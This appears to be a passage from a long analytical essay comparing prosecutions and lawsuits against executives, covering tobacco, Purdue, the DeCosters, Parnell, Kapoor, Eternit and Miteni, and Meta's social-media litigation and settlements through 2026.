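The basic offense is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony, punishable by up to three years, if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead, or has a previous conviction under the same law.

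Under fraud law, a cigarette company president was safer if his scientists reported to lawyers and he never saw their results. That ignorance would have helped him much less under the *Park* rule, because the jury would have asked what he had the authority to prevent.

### Why the doctrine missed cigarettes

For most of the twentieth century, the FDA treated ordinary cigarettes as outside its authority. It did seize two brands in the 1950s, because their makers claimed that one prevented respiratory disease and the other helped people lose weight. Courts agreed that these claims made the cigarettes drugs. A company that merely denied that smoking caused cancer made no such claim.

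In 1996, the FDA changed its position and claimed authority over cigarettes in general. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) points out that the FDA had expressly disavowed this authority since its creation. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a majority of five, reasoned that if cigarettes were drugs or medical devices, the law would require them to be safe. The FDA had concluded that they were very dangerous, so it would have had to ban them. But Congress had passed several laws on cigarette labels and advertising that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, so she concluded that it could not have meant to give the FDA this power.

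That changed in 2009 with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. The act extended the existing criminal offenses to adulterated and misbranded tobacco products. A tobacco product is misbranded if its labeling or advertising is false or misleading in any respect. In principle, a cigarette company president who could have stopped a false advertisement and didn't may now be guilty of a misdemeanor, even if he believed the advertisement was true.

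No prosecutor is publicly known to have used the doctrine against a cigarette executive since then. The FDA has relied mainly on warning letters, civil fines and court orders. In 2022 the government sued several small e-cigarette makers for selling without authorization and named some of their owners, but it sought injunctions. The O'Neill Institute says it isn't clear why no prosecutor has brought criminal charges over the marketing of cigarettes, and suggests that officials may fear looking hostile to business. A simpler reason is that the companies had largely stopped denying the dangers before 2009, and the new offenses don't apply to older lies.

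### Purdue's executives and the DeCosters

The closest parallel to tobacco is Purdue, which sold the slow-release opioid painkiller OxyContin. In May 2007 an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to a felony. It admitted that some of its employees had, with intent to defraud or mislead, marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers.

Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors: Michael Friedman, the president; Howard Udell, the chief lawyer; and Paul Goldenheim, the former medical director. They admitted that they had been responsible officers with the power to prevent the false marketing, but not that they had known about it. The judge sentenced each to three years of probation and 400 hours of community service. Together they paid $34.5 million.

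So prosecutors convicted the president of a company that had misled people about addiction without having to prove what he believed. They never convicted a tobacco executive this way. But the same doctrine may have let the three men off lightly, because a misdemeanor that requires no admission of knowledge is a convenient compromise when the two sides disagree about what an executive knew. The New York Times reported in 2018 that line prosecutors had recommended felony charges against the men and that senior Justice Department officials hadn't supported that.

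Because of the convictions, the federal health department also excluded the three men from doing business with its programs for 20 years, later cut to 12. This hurt them more than probation, because few drug companies could employ an executive under such a ban. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit agreed that the convictions allowed an exclusion, but told the department to justify its length. The financial penalties were easier to recover from. Massachusetts later alleged that Purdue's board had voted to pay Friedman $3 million and Udell $5 million after their pleas.

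Austin DeCoster and his son Peter went to prison under the same doctrine. They ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Health officials confirmed more than 1,900 illnesses, and producers recalled over half a billion eggs. The company pleaded guilty to bribing a federal inspector, selling eggs with false dates, and selling contaminated eggs. In 2014, the DeCosters each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for the contaminated eggs. Prosecutors accepted that they had no evidence that either man knew of the contamination when the company sold the eggs.

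At sentencing, the judge considered that tests had found salmonella in the company's barns for years and that the DeCosters had not done enough about it. He gave each man three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the sentences two to one in 2016, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year.

### Whether punishment without intent is fair

Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, objected that "guilt is personal". Nothing in the record showed that Dotterweich had known about the bad shipments or taken part in them. Murphy thought the company or its shareholders might reasonably hold Dotterweich to account for bad management. But he wouldn't attach the stigma of a criminal conviction to someone with no bad intention unless Congress had clearly said so.

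Justice Potter Stewart made a narrower complaint in *Park*. He agreed that a careless executive could be guilty, but he thought the trial judge should have told the jury that it could convict Park only if it found him careless. Without that instruction, a jury might convict a man for being president of a company where something had gone wrong.

The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the public can expect unusual vigilance from people who choose to run businesses that affect public health. The majority admitted that this duty is demanding and perhaps onerous. But it said the law doesn't require the impossible, so an executive who had no power to prevent a violation isn't guilty.

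This is a good answer for fines and for executives who have had a warning. Park had a letter from the FDA, and the DeCosters had years of bad test results. In practice, both cases were about negligence. It is a weaker answer for an executive who set up a sensible system, checked it, and went to prison because a subordinate got around it. He might have had the power to prevent the violation, but it is hard to say what he should have done differently. The judge who dissented in the DeCosters' appeal thought nobody should go to prison for this offense without proof of a guilty mind. One judge in the majority voted to uphold the sentences because he read the record as showing that the DeCosters were negligent.

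Prosecutors can avoid much of the unfairness by charging only people who ignored a warning. That was Frankfurter's solution too, but it makes an executive's freedom depend on a prosecutor's good sense. Requiring proof of negligence would meet most of Stewart's objection and would still have let prosecutors charge a cigarette company president who avoided reading his company's research.

### Stewart Parnell and John Kapoor

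In other cases prosecutors did prove intent, and the sentences were much longer. Stewart Parnell ran Peanut Corporation of America, a fairly small company whose peanut butter and peanut paste went into many other firms' products. In 2008 and 2009 its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. *Criminal Cases about Consumer Products*, a page by the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, puts the number sickened at 20,000. Officials confirmed about 700 cases, so the larger figure must be an estimate that includes unreported illnesses.

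In 2014 a jury convicted Parnell of fraud, conspiracy, obstruction and selling adulterated food with intent to defraud. His company had given customers laboratory certificates that falsely showed its products were free of salmonella. When test results held up one shipment, Parnell wrote in an email, "Just ship it." Two former managers of the company's Georgia plant pleaded guilty and testified against him. In September 2015 the judge sentenced Parnell to 28 years, which ASH calls the harshest penalty on record for food-borne illness.

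Prosecutors had to prove that Parnell had lied to his customers about tests. They didn't charge him with killing anyone, so they didn't have to prove that a particular jar of peanut butter had caused a particular death, which would have been much harder.

John Kapoor founded Insys Therapeutics, which sold Subsys, a fentanyl spray approved for severe pain in cancer patients. The company bribed doctors to prescribe it, often disguising the payments as speaking fees. It also set up an office whose employees misled insurers about patients' diagnoses so that the insurers would pay for Subsys for people who didn't have cancer. In May 2019 a Boston jury convicted Kapoor and four other former executives and managers of racketeering conspiracy under RICO, the law that the tobacco task force had decided not to use. The judge sentenced Kapoor to five and a half years in prison.

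Prosecutors could tie Kapoor to the payments because people just below him testified. Michael Babich, a former chief executive of Insys, and Alec Burlakoff, its former head of sales, both pleaded guilty and became government witnesses. The jury also saw company records that compared what Insys paid each doctor with what it earned from that doctor's prescriptions. Kapoor's views on how addictive fentanyl was didn't matter much, because paying a doctor to prescribe it was a crime regardless.

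### Asbestos at Casale Monferrato

Italian prosecutors have spent more than a decade trying to convict Stephan Schmidheiny, a Swiss industrialist, over a disease that takes as long to appear as lung cancer from smoking. He ran the Eternit asbestos cement factory at Casale Monferrato, in northwest Italy, from 1976 to 1986. Asbestos dust from the factory killed workers and also townspeople who had never worked there.

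In the first trial, prosecutors charged Schmidheiny with causing an environmental disaster. On February 13, 2012, a court in Turin sentenced him and a Belgian shareholder, Jean-Louis de Cartier de Marchienne, to 16 years, according to il Giornale's *Eternit, la Cassazione annulla la condanna a Schmidheiny* (2026). An appeal court raised Schmidheiny's sentence to 18 years. In 2014 Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, annulled it because the time limit had run out. The judges treated the disaster as having ended when the factory closed in 1986, even though people were still dying from it.

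Prosecutors then sought to convict him of intentional homicide for the deaths. In 2023 the trial court instead convicted him of aggravated manslaughter, which requires negligence, and sentenced him to 12 years. The time limit for this charge ran from each death, not from the closing of the factory. In April 2025 an appeal court reduced the sentence to nine and a half years.

This sentence was also overturned. In February 2026 the Court of Cassation sent the case back because nobody had translated the appeal judgment into German for Schmidheiny, according to Sky TG24's *Eternit bis, la Cassazione dispone un nuovo appello per Schmidheiny* (2026). The case returned to Cassation, and on November 10 the judges annulled the conviction and ordered a new appeal, although the prosecutor general had asked them to confirm the conviction.

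Il Post's *La Cassazione ha disposto un nuovo appello per l'industriale svizzero Stephan Schmidheiny* (2026) reports that the case against Schmidheiny began with 392 victims and that acquittals and time limits had reduced them to 91. In November the court ruled that it was too late to punish him for another 25 of the deaths, which leaves 66. He is now 79 and has no final conviction.

The evidence against Schmidheiny is stronger than most of the evidence prosecutors had against tobacco executives. In 1976 he held a conference on the dangers of asbestos for his senior managers in Neuss, West Germany. The company then prepared a manual on how to answer worried workers, neighbors and journalists. His lawyers argue that he was trying to make the factories safer, which is a plausible reading of part of the conference, but he could hardly claim that he didn't know about the danger.

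Medical causation is also easier to prove for asbestos than for smoking. Many of the victims had mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that is rare without exposure to asbestos. But prosecutors have still had to show that exposure during Schmidheiny's ten years in charge, not just exposure before 1976, contributed to the deaths.

### Polluted water in Veneto

Italian prosecutors have so far had more success in the trial of managers from Miteni, a chemical company. The company's factory at Trissino, near Vicenza, had made PFAS since the late 1960s. These chemicals persist in the environment and the body, and are linked to cancer and other diseases. In 2013 the regional environmental agency found them in local groundwater and drinking water. The pollution affected an estimated 350,000 people, who couldn't have detected it themselves.

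On June 26, 2025, a court in Vicenza convicted 11 of 15 former managers of crimes that included intentionally poisoning water and causing an environmental disaster. According to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *PFAS Contamination Case in Veneto*, the court found that managers had knowingly discharged toxic substances for decades. The trial took about four years and more than 140 hearings. The environmental agency had analyzed over 50,000 samples since 2013, so prosecutors had scientific evidence that didn't depend on a confession from anyone at Miteni.

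The sentences ranged from two years and eight months to 17 years and six months, and totaled 141 years. The court also awarded compensation to more than 300 parties, including €58 million to the environment ministry and between €15,000 and €20,000 each to residents and community groups. It awarded nothing to former Miteni workers, although a labor tribunal had recognized a month earlier that PFAS exposure caused one worker's fatal cancer.

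Three of the convicted managers are Japanese, and two of those three came from Mitsubishi Corporation, a former parent of Miteni. According to Insurance Journal's *Executives Get Combined 141 Years in Prison for Italy PFAS Spill* (2025), the court held Mitsubishi and a later owner of Miteni liable for damages alongside the individuals. So the managers may well pay little of the compensation themselves, as usually happens when a company can afford to pay.

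This was a first ruling, and in Italy prison sentences normally begin only after appeals. The Eternit case is a good reason not to treat the 2025 convictions as settled. Telenuovo's *Class action per il risarcimento da Pfas e per la bonifica* (2026) reports that in November 2026 campaigners announced a class action for everyone exposed, and it mentions no judgment after those convictions.

### How the Sacklers sought a release

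The Sackler family, who owned Purdue and sat on its board, were not among the executives who pleaded guilty in 2007. Over roughly the next decade they took about $11 billion out of the company, though much of it went to taxes. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits over opioids. It pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020, and the family paid $225 million to settle the government's civil claims. Prosecutors have not charged any member of the family.

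The Sacklers didn't file for bankruptcy themselves, but they sought a release from civil claims over opioids. In 2021 a judge approved a plan that would have given them one in return for about $4.3 billion. The release would have covered even fraud and bound victims who hadn't agreed to it. The family later raised its offer to as much as $6 billion.

The Supreme Court rejected the plan 5–4 in June 2024, in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that bankruptcy law doesn't let a court cancel claims against people who haven't filed for bankruptcy, unless the claimants consent. He pointed out that the Sacklers were asking for more than a bankrupt person can get. A person who files must make nearly all of his assets available to creditors and usually remains liable for fraud claims. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in dissent that the decision would devastate opioid victims, most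 of whom had voted for the plan, because without the release they might receive nothing.

That prediction was too pessimistic. The parties negotiated a new settlement worth $7.4 billion, and Judge Sean Lane approved it in November 2025. The family pays up to $6.5 billion over 15 years and gives up Purdue. That is only a little more than it had already offered by 2024, and victims had to wait longer for their money, but claimants lose the right to sue the Sacklers only if they agree to release them. Knoa Pharma (2026), which took over Purdue's business, announced a new chief executive that July.

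Richard Sackler, a former president of Purdue, and his wife also face the loss of their mansion in Greenwich, Connecticut, whose sale is to help fund the settlement. They tried to stop the sale, but Judge Lane refused in October 2026 to reconsider or pause it, and he didn't rule out evicting them, according to *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026).

No tobacco executive has faced anything like this, and the main reason is probably financial. Purdue couldn't pay what it owed, and its owners had taken billions out of the company, which creditors can try to recover in a bankruptcy. Philip Morris could pay its settlements out of future sales, and its thousands of shareholders hadn't run the company, so nobody needed to pursue its executives' personal assets.

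The ruling also affects bankruptcies that don't involve opioids. Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event* reports that bankruptcy judges at an industry event were still working out how to apply the ban on releases without consent. One question is whether a creditor who fails to object has consented.

### Which differences from tobacco matter

The table compares these prosecutions with the federal investigation of tobacco executives. Delay means the rough time between the conduct and the charges.

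| Case | Charge or statute | Proof of intent | Identifiable victims | Insider witnesses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco executives | Perjury, false statements and fraud considered, none charged | Needed | Many, but hard to link to one executive | Very few | Up to 45 years |
| Purdue executives | Misdemeanor under food and drug law | Not needed | Not needed for the pleas | Not tested at trial | At least 6 years |
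| DeCosters | Same misdemeanor | Not needed | Yes, through the outbreak | Not tested at trial | About 4 years |
| Parnell | Fraud and felony food violations | Needed | Yes, through the outbreak | Two plant managers | 4 to 5 years |
| Kapoor | RICO conspiracy | Needed | Patients and insurers | Former chief executive and head of sales | 2 to 5 years |
| Schmidheiny | Manslaughter under Italian law | Negligence is enough | Yes, by name | Company papers mattered more | About 30 years |
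| Miteni managers | Water poisoning and environmental disaster | Needed | A population of about 350,000 | Water samples were central | Up to several decades |

The need to prove intent only partly explains why tobacco executives escaped personal liability, because prosecutors proved intent against Parnell and Kapoor. Those prosecutors had testimony from managers who had pleaded guilty and wanted shorter sentences, which the tobacco task force mostly lacked and which had been the main strength of the cigarette smuggling cases. They also had a simple lie or a plain crime to prove, which the task force mostly lacked too. The tobacco executives could argue about what "addictive" meant, which left more room for dispute than whether a laboratory certificate was genuine.

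Delay seems to matter almost as much. Prosecutors charged Parnell and Kapoor within about five years, while their colleagues could still testify and their emails still existed. The Eternit case shows that a delay of thirty years can undermine a prosecution even when prosecutors have named victims, good documents and no need to prove intent. The Miteni convictions are the exception, perhaps because inspectors could still measure the pollution.

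Identifiable victims seem to matter less than one might expect. They helped investigators find the contaminated eggs and peanut butter, and they make it harder for a prosecutor to drop a case. But only Schmidheiny's prosecutors had to prove that the defendant had caused a death. Tobacco prosecutors could likewise have charged fraud without proving that any smoker got sick.

The O'Neill Institute also points out that successful prosecutions usually concern conduct that breaks a specific law or goes well beyond normal business, such as bribery or selling a contaminated product. Unlike peanut butter, which is harmful only when something has gone wrong, cigarettes harm people who use them as the maker intended. That helps explain why no executive has been convicted for selling cigarettes. But OxyContin was also legal, and the Purdue executives were convicted over how their company had described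 it.

Company size probably also helped prosecutors. Parnell and the DeCosters managed their businesses closely, and Insys was a young company with a dominant founder. Cigarette companies had many more layers of management.

These comparisons have a serious weakness because most of the cases were included only after prosecutors won convictions. Suppose insiders testified in 80 percent of successful prosecutions of executives. That would mean little if they also testified in 80 percent of the failed ones. In 1980, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three teenagers burned to death in a Pinto. Prosecutors hadn't charged any of Ford's executives. General Motors paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case over ignition switches that the company linked to 124 deaths, and no employee faced charges.

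BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers. Prosecutors dropped manslaughter charges against two supervisors on the rig, and a jury acquitted a BP vice president of lying about how much oil was leaking. ASH cites the company's plea as proof that companies "and their executives" can be criminally responsible. A fair test would also have to include investigations that ended without charges, but prosecutors rarely publish what they found in those.

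## Social media executives in court

No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged an executive of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to teenagers. Civil suits seeking to hold an executive responsible have usually targeted Mark Zuckerberg, who founded the company and still runs it. On paper he should be much easier to hold liable than a tobacco president, because he is alive, he controls most of the shareholder votes, he has often spoken publicly about safety, and the company's internal messages are fairly recent. Families, shareholders and the state of New Mexico have sued him personally, but none is known to have won a judgment against him.

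### What Meta's staff found

The families' accusation closely resembles the one against the cigarette companies. They say employees repeatedly warned Zuckerberg that Instagram and Facebook weren't safe for children, and that he ignored the findings and chose not to share them publicly (Mekelburg, 2024, *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability in Meta Addiction Suits*). Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, goes further, saying Meta's executives lied about what they knew (JURIST, 2026, *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*).

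Some of the internal evidence is now public because New Mexico took Meta to trial. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a May 2020 presentation that called approval and acceptance "huge rewards for teens". A graphic in the presentation showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions leading to less time spent. An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behavior associated with problematic use. In a June 2019 document about "groomers", adults who seek out children to abuse them, staff reported that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers.

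On their own, these documents show what Meta's staff knew, much as William Dunn's memos did for Philip Morris. A family suing Zuckerberg would still have to show what information reached him and what he did about it.

Meta denies the allegations. It says it uses technology to stop suspicious adults from finding or contacting teenagers, and that it helps the police catch offenders.

The science is also much less settled than it was for smoking. The New Mexico judge found that problematic social media use is "a cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's young people. Their major depressive episodes more than doubled in about a decade, and the share of high school students reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness was 16 percent higher in 2023 than in 2013. The judge also relied on a 2023 Surgeon General's advisory, which warned that features such as infinite scroll could encourage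 excessive use, and on a Stanford psychiatrist who said she was seeing "an explosion" of patients addicted to digital media.

This evidence is plausible, but trends and clinical experience can't easily separate the effects of social media from those of everything else that changed over those years. The judge acknowledged that genes, family, neighborhood and abuse all affect mental health. He also cited a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It listed gun violence, poverty and isolation among the proposed explanations for the decline, and concluded that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Researchers have found no effect of social media comparable in size to the twentyfold increase in lung cancer among heavy smokers.

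However, some of the accusations don't depend on that dispute. If Meta told parents Instagram was safe while its own tests showed the app recommending teenagers to groomers, a court can decide whether the company misled parents without deciding what causes depression.

### The April 2024 ruling

By late 2024, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap faced more than 1,000 suits in state and federal courts in California. Only 25 named Zuckerberg personally, alleging that he fraudulently or negligently concealed or misrepresented the dangers to young users. The federal cases are before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California.

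*Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss Pursuant to Rule 12(b)(6)* (Jones, 2023) argues that an executive isn't liable merely because of his position, that the plaintiffs hadn't relied on anything Zuckerberg said, and that his statements were either opinions or true. A tobacco president would have used almost exactly the same defenses. The motion also argues that the First Amendment protects what Zuckerberg told Congress from civil suits. If that's right, a smoker could not have sued William Campbell for damages over his 1994 testimony either, although the perjury law would still apply to both men.

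The April ruling depended on whether Zuckerberg had a duty to tell users anything. Staying silent about a danger is generally fraud or negligence only if the law required the person to speak. In *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss* (Warren, 2024), the families argued that he had this duty and had concealed evidence of harm. On April 15, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that he didn't have to disclose safety information without a "special relationship" with Meta's users (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

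The law professor Goldman approved of this in *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability for Social Media "Addiction"*. The families had never dealt with Zuckerberg personally, and Goldman thought they had overreached by trying to impose a duty of disclosure on anyone whom the public recognizes. His objection to that duty seems right. It would be very broad, requiring every famous executive to personally warn every customer, yet it would oddly exempt executives who aren't well known.

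But the ruling leaves a gap. A company may well have a duty to warn its customers, but if the person who decides that it should keep quiet has no duty of his own, he isn't liable for the silence. The families' lawyers tried to close the gap by also arguing that Zuckerberg was liable as an officer who had taken part in Meta's wrong, but they raised this so late that the judge didn't rule on it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* let them revise their complaint and try again.

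### The November 2024 ruling

The revised complaint relied on the personal participation rule. The families called Zuckerberg the "guiding spirit" behind Meta's concealment, according to KSL's *Meta's Zuckerberg not liable in lawsuits over social media harm to children*. They brought their claims under the laws of 13 states, and he asked the judge to dismiss those claims too, in *Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss Personal Injury Plaintiffs' Corporate-Officer Liability Claims* (2024).

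Under the test Judge Gonzalez Rogers used, an officer is liable if he took part in the wrongful act, cooperated in it, or "specifically directed the particular act to be done", according to the law firm ZwillGen. The families had four main arguments for saying that Zuckerberg met it:

- he controlled Meta, both as a shareholder and in the design of its products;
- he knew that the way the platforms engaged young users put them at risk;
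- he had refused to allocate resources to child safety and well-being;
- he had publicly vouched for the platforms' safety.

On November 7 the judge ruled that this wasn't enough. "Control of corporate activity alone is insufficient," she wrote, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News. She found that the families had not plausibly alleged that he "directed the suppression of material information".

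As an example of what was missing, she noted that nobody had alleged that Zuckerberg told an employee to suppress an internal report that Meta was going to disclose, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. An email from him telling a researcher to drop an unwelcome finding from a public report would presumably have been enough, and so might evidence that he personally approved a safety claim after reading a study that contradicted it. In either case he would have personally affected the information users received, whereas knowing about a danger and running the company only put him in a position to do so.

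The argument about resources is the hardest of the four to dismiss. A chief executive who refuses to pay for child safety has done more than hold a title, because he has personally made a decision with foreseeable results. But the families had sued Zuckerberg for concealment, and refusing to spend money doesn't conceal anything. The same facts might fit a claim that he carelessly made the product more dangerous, though the families would then have to show that he personally owed them a duty of care, which could be just as difficult.

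The ruling also required facts that outsiders rarely have when they sue. Private instructions are in company files, which plaintiffs usually get only if their case survives. This was less of a problem here than it was for smokers, because the suits against Meta were going ahead and would expose its files anyway. Judge Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged that this evidence might show "more active participation" by Zuckerberg, Mekelburg reported. Previn Warren, the families' lawyer, said they would keep looking for it.

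Similar claims against Juul's founders and directors had survived at this stage. Zuckerberg had more power over Meta than any of those men had over Juul, but the Juul plaintiffs had described the defendants' actions in more detail.

New Mexico also sued Zuckerberg along with Meta, but on May 30, 2024, Judge Bryan Biedscheid dropped him from the case and kept the company in. Bryan (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg's request to be dropped from a lawsuit*, reports that the judge said this could change depending on the evidence. Torrez's office said it would keep considering whether to name him.

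### The shareholder suit

Meta's shareholders got Zuckerberg further into a trial than the families did, but their case was about privacy rather than harm to teenagers. In 2012 Facebook agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to get users' permission before sharing their data. Shareholders began a derivative suit in Delaware in 2018, and in 2019 the commission fined the company $5 billion for breaking the agreement. The defendants in the suit included Zuckerberg, the former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, the investor and director Marc Andreessen, and other current and former leaders. The shareholders eventually demanded that they personally repay the company's fines and legal costs, a claim that Stocktwits' *Mark Zuckerberg, Meta Investors Settle $8 Billion Lawsuit Over Facebook Privacy Violations* puts at $8 billion.

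The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled on its second day. Andreessen had been due to testify that day, and Zuckerberg and Sandberg the following week. The settlement spared all three from testifying in public about what they had known.

The parties disclosed the settlement amount that November. It was $190 million, a little over 2 percent of the claim, and it came from insurance, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Because the suit was derivative, the money goes to Meta, whose leaders were being sued. Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 percent of the company, so he would indirectly share in the recovery. Meta also agreed to monitor privacy more closely, make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems, and adopt a code of conduct for directors.

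The deal needed a Delaware judge's approval, and she set a hearing for April 7, 2026, according to a securities filing by Meta. The defendants may have had a good case, and $190 million is large for a settlement of this kind. But it would deter almost no one, because an executive who expects an insurer to pay has little reason to behave differently.

### The verdicts against the company

Plaintiffs did much better against Meta itself in 2026. On March 24, a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled people about its platforms' dangers to children. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports that the jurors took only a day to decide.

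The judge had told the jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who either used the platforms because nobody had properly told them of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. The jurors settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. This approach avoided the problem of reliance that had defeated so many smokers. The state didn't have to find a single teenager who had read and believed a particular statement, because the jury could estimate how many young people were affected.

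The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owed $4.2 million. Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, both testified, but neither was a defendant.

In August, Judge Biedscheid ruled on the second half of New Mexico's case, in which the state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million toward repairing the damage, including money for prevention and screening. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared this to making a polluter pay for a cleanup. The two sums total $942 million, which is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, based on the figure of about $60 billion in Fortune (2026).

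New Mexico's next penalty was far larger, at $25 billion. A separate jury found in September that Facebook had deceived the state's residents about privacy and about how it policed false or violent content. Much of the case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data from as many as 87 million profiles. The jurors counted more than 43 million violations. Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty on October 21, at about $580 for each violation, with 15 percent annual interest.

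His findings matter more for executives than the amount does. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he found senior leaders, including Zuckerberg and Sandberg, had created a calculated strategy to mislead consumers. Among other things, they oversaw the writing of what they called a "song sheet" to coordinate the company's public answers. He also found that Zuckerberg knew about the deception.

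Overseeing the preparation of misleading answers is the kind of participation that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had found missing from the families' complaint. But the answers concerned privacy, not what Zuckerberg did with research on teenagers. The judgment also orders only Meta to pay, just as Kessler's judgment bound only the tobacco companies.

The penalty may also shrink, because Meta plans to appeal and has some good arguments. For some counts the jurors put the number of violations at 2.1 million, roughly the state's population, which includes people who had never used Facebook. Meta's lawyer objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The company had argued for no more than $3.4 billion, while the state wanted between $35 billion and $40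 billion.

### The August settlement

The biggest case against Meta ended before a jury could decide it. The trial opened in Oakland in mid-August and covered the claims of four states (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey). Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that officials of 29 states were seeking penalties and changes to the platforms, and that Meta calculated a loss could cost it up to $1.4 trillion, which is close to its market value.

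Jurors heard from two Meta whistleblowers and a psychology expert, among others. Mosseri testified briefly at the end of a Tuesday and was due to return the next morning, according to the Daily Journal. The parties announced a settlement instead, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered it on August 26. A settlement had again cut short an executive's testimony, although Mosseri had already answered questions in Los Angeles.

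The states put the settlement at up to $17.1 billion, but about $12.2 billion is guaranteed. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that reviewed the exhibits, found ten guaranteed installments of about $1.17 billion each. The first was due by September 26, 2026, and the others fall due each January from 2027. The guaranteed total also includes $75 million for the states' costs and $459 million to settle claims related to Cambridge Analytica.

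Meta owes the other $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept similar limits for teenagers and their owners meet conditions on their own payments. The judge doubted that this would happen. A typical guaranteed installment is about 2 percent of what Meta earned in 2025. The states must report at least half of the money as restitution for tax purposes, which should let Meta deduct that part. Deducting half of the guaranteed money would save Meta about $1.3 billion at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent.

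The release in Meta's agreement with the states closely follows the tobacco agreement in its treatment of executives. The "Released Parties" include Meta's past and present officers and directors, as well as the company. The states give up known and unknown claims arising from the conduct they alleged, which was misleading the public about the risks to young people and collecting the data of children under 13, so they can no longer sue Zuckerberg for that conduct. He didn't have to pay or admit anything in return, and Meta also denies liability.

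Section IV of the agreement lists what the states keep. The most important exception is criminal liability, so a state prosecutor could still charge an executive with fraud. The states also keep claims about taxes and the environment, most antitrust claims, and securities claims based on owning Meta's shares. Private individuals keep their claims, as do school districts, cities and tribes that already have suits pending. Another exception covers investigations listed in a letter from Colorado's attorney general, which is not attached to the agreement.

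**The changes to the apps** are more detailed than anything the cigarette companies accepted. Unless a parent agrees otherwise, Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day across its platforms, not counting messages and long videos, and must hide the number of likes. It must also block teenagers' access from midnight to 6 a.m. An independent auditor will check compliance. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the auditor can see internal documents and raw data, question staff, and report directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

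| | Tobacco companies, 1998 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Released from the states' civil claims | Released from the states' civil claims |
| Criminal liability | Not released | Not released |
| Injured individuals | Can still sue | Can still sue |
| Local governments | Released as far as the states could bind them | Those with pending suits keep their claims |
| Payments | About $206 billion over 25 years, then indefinitely | $12.2 billion to $17.2 billion over ten years |
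| Effect of lower sales | Payments fall | None on the guaranteed payments |
| Independent auditor | Calculates the payments | Checks the changes to the apps |
| Information for the public | Archive of internal documents | Audit reports apparently confidential |

Meta's payment terms are better designed as a punishment than the tobacco companies' terms were. Smokers bore much of the cost of the tobacco payments, but Meta's guaranteed installments are fixed and most of its users pay nothing, so more of the cost should fall on shareholders. The states also have no financial interest in teenagers spending more time on Instagram.

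Both agreements address the worry that a company bound by the rules will lose business to rivals that aren't. The tobacco agreement reduced the signing companies' payments if they lost market share, while Meta's agreement requires it to pay more and further limit teenagers' use if its rivals accept the same terms.

The secrecy is worse than in the 1998 tobacco settlement. People can now read what Helmut Wakeham told Joseph Cullman because of the tobacco archive. If the states have to keep Meta's audit reports confidential, as Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix, parents won't see the data. Families trying to find out what an executive knew won't see it either.

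As with tobacco, there is no public sign that the states tried to exclude from the release executives who had knowingly deceived people. They were in a stronger position than their predecessors in 1998, because a jury was already hearing evidence and the penalties could in theory have bankrupted the company. But they had not sued Zuckerberg, and he had already won dismissal from the suits that did name him. They probably saw a claim against him as a small thing to give up for $12 billion and enforceable limits on the apps.

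### Who can still sue

New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the settlement, even though India Currents lists Florida among the states that led the original investigation. Texas seems to have negotiated a large payment of its own, which would explain why Meta puts the total at about $18 billion rather than $17.1 billion.
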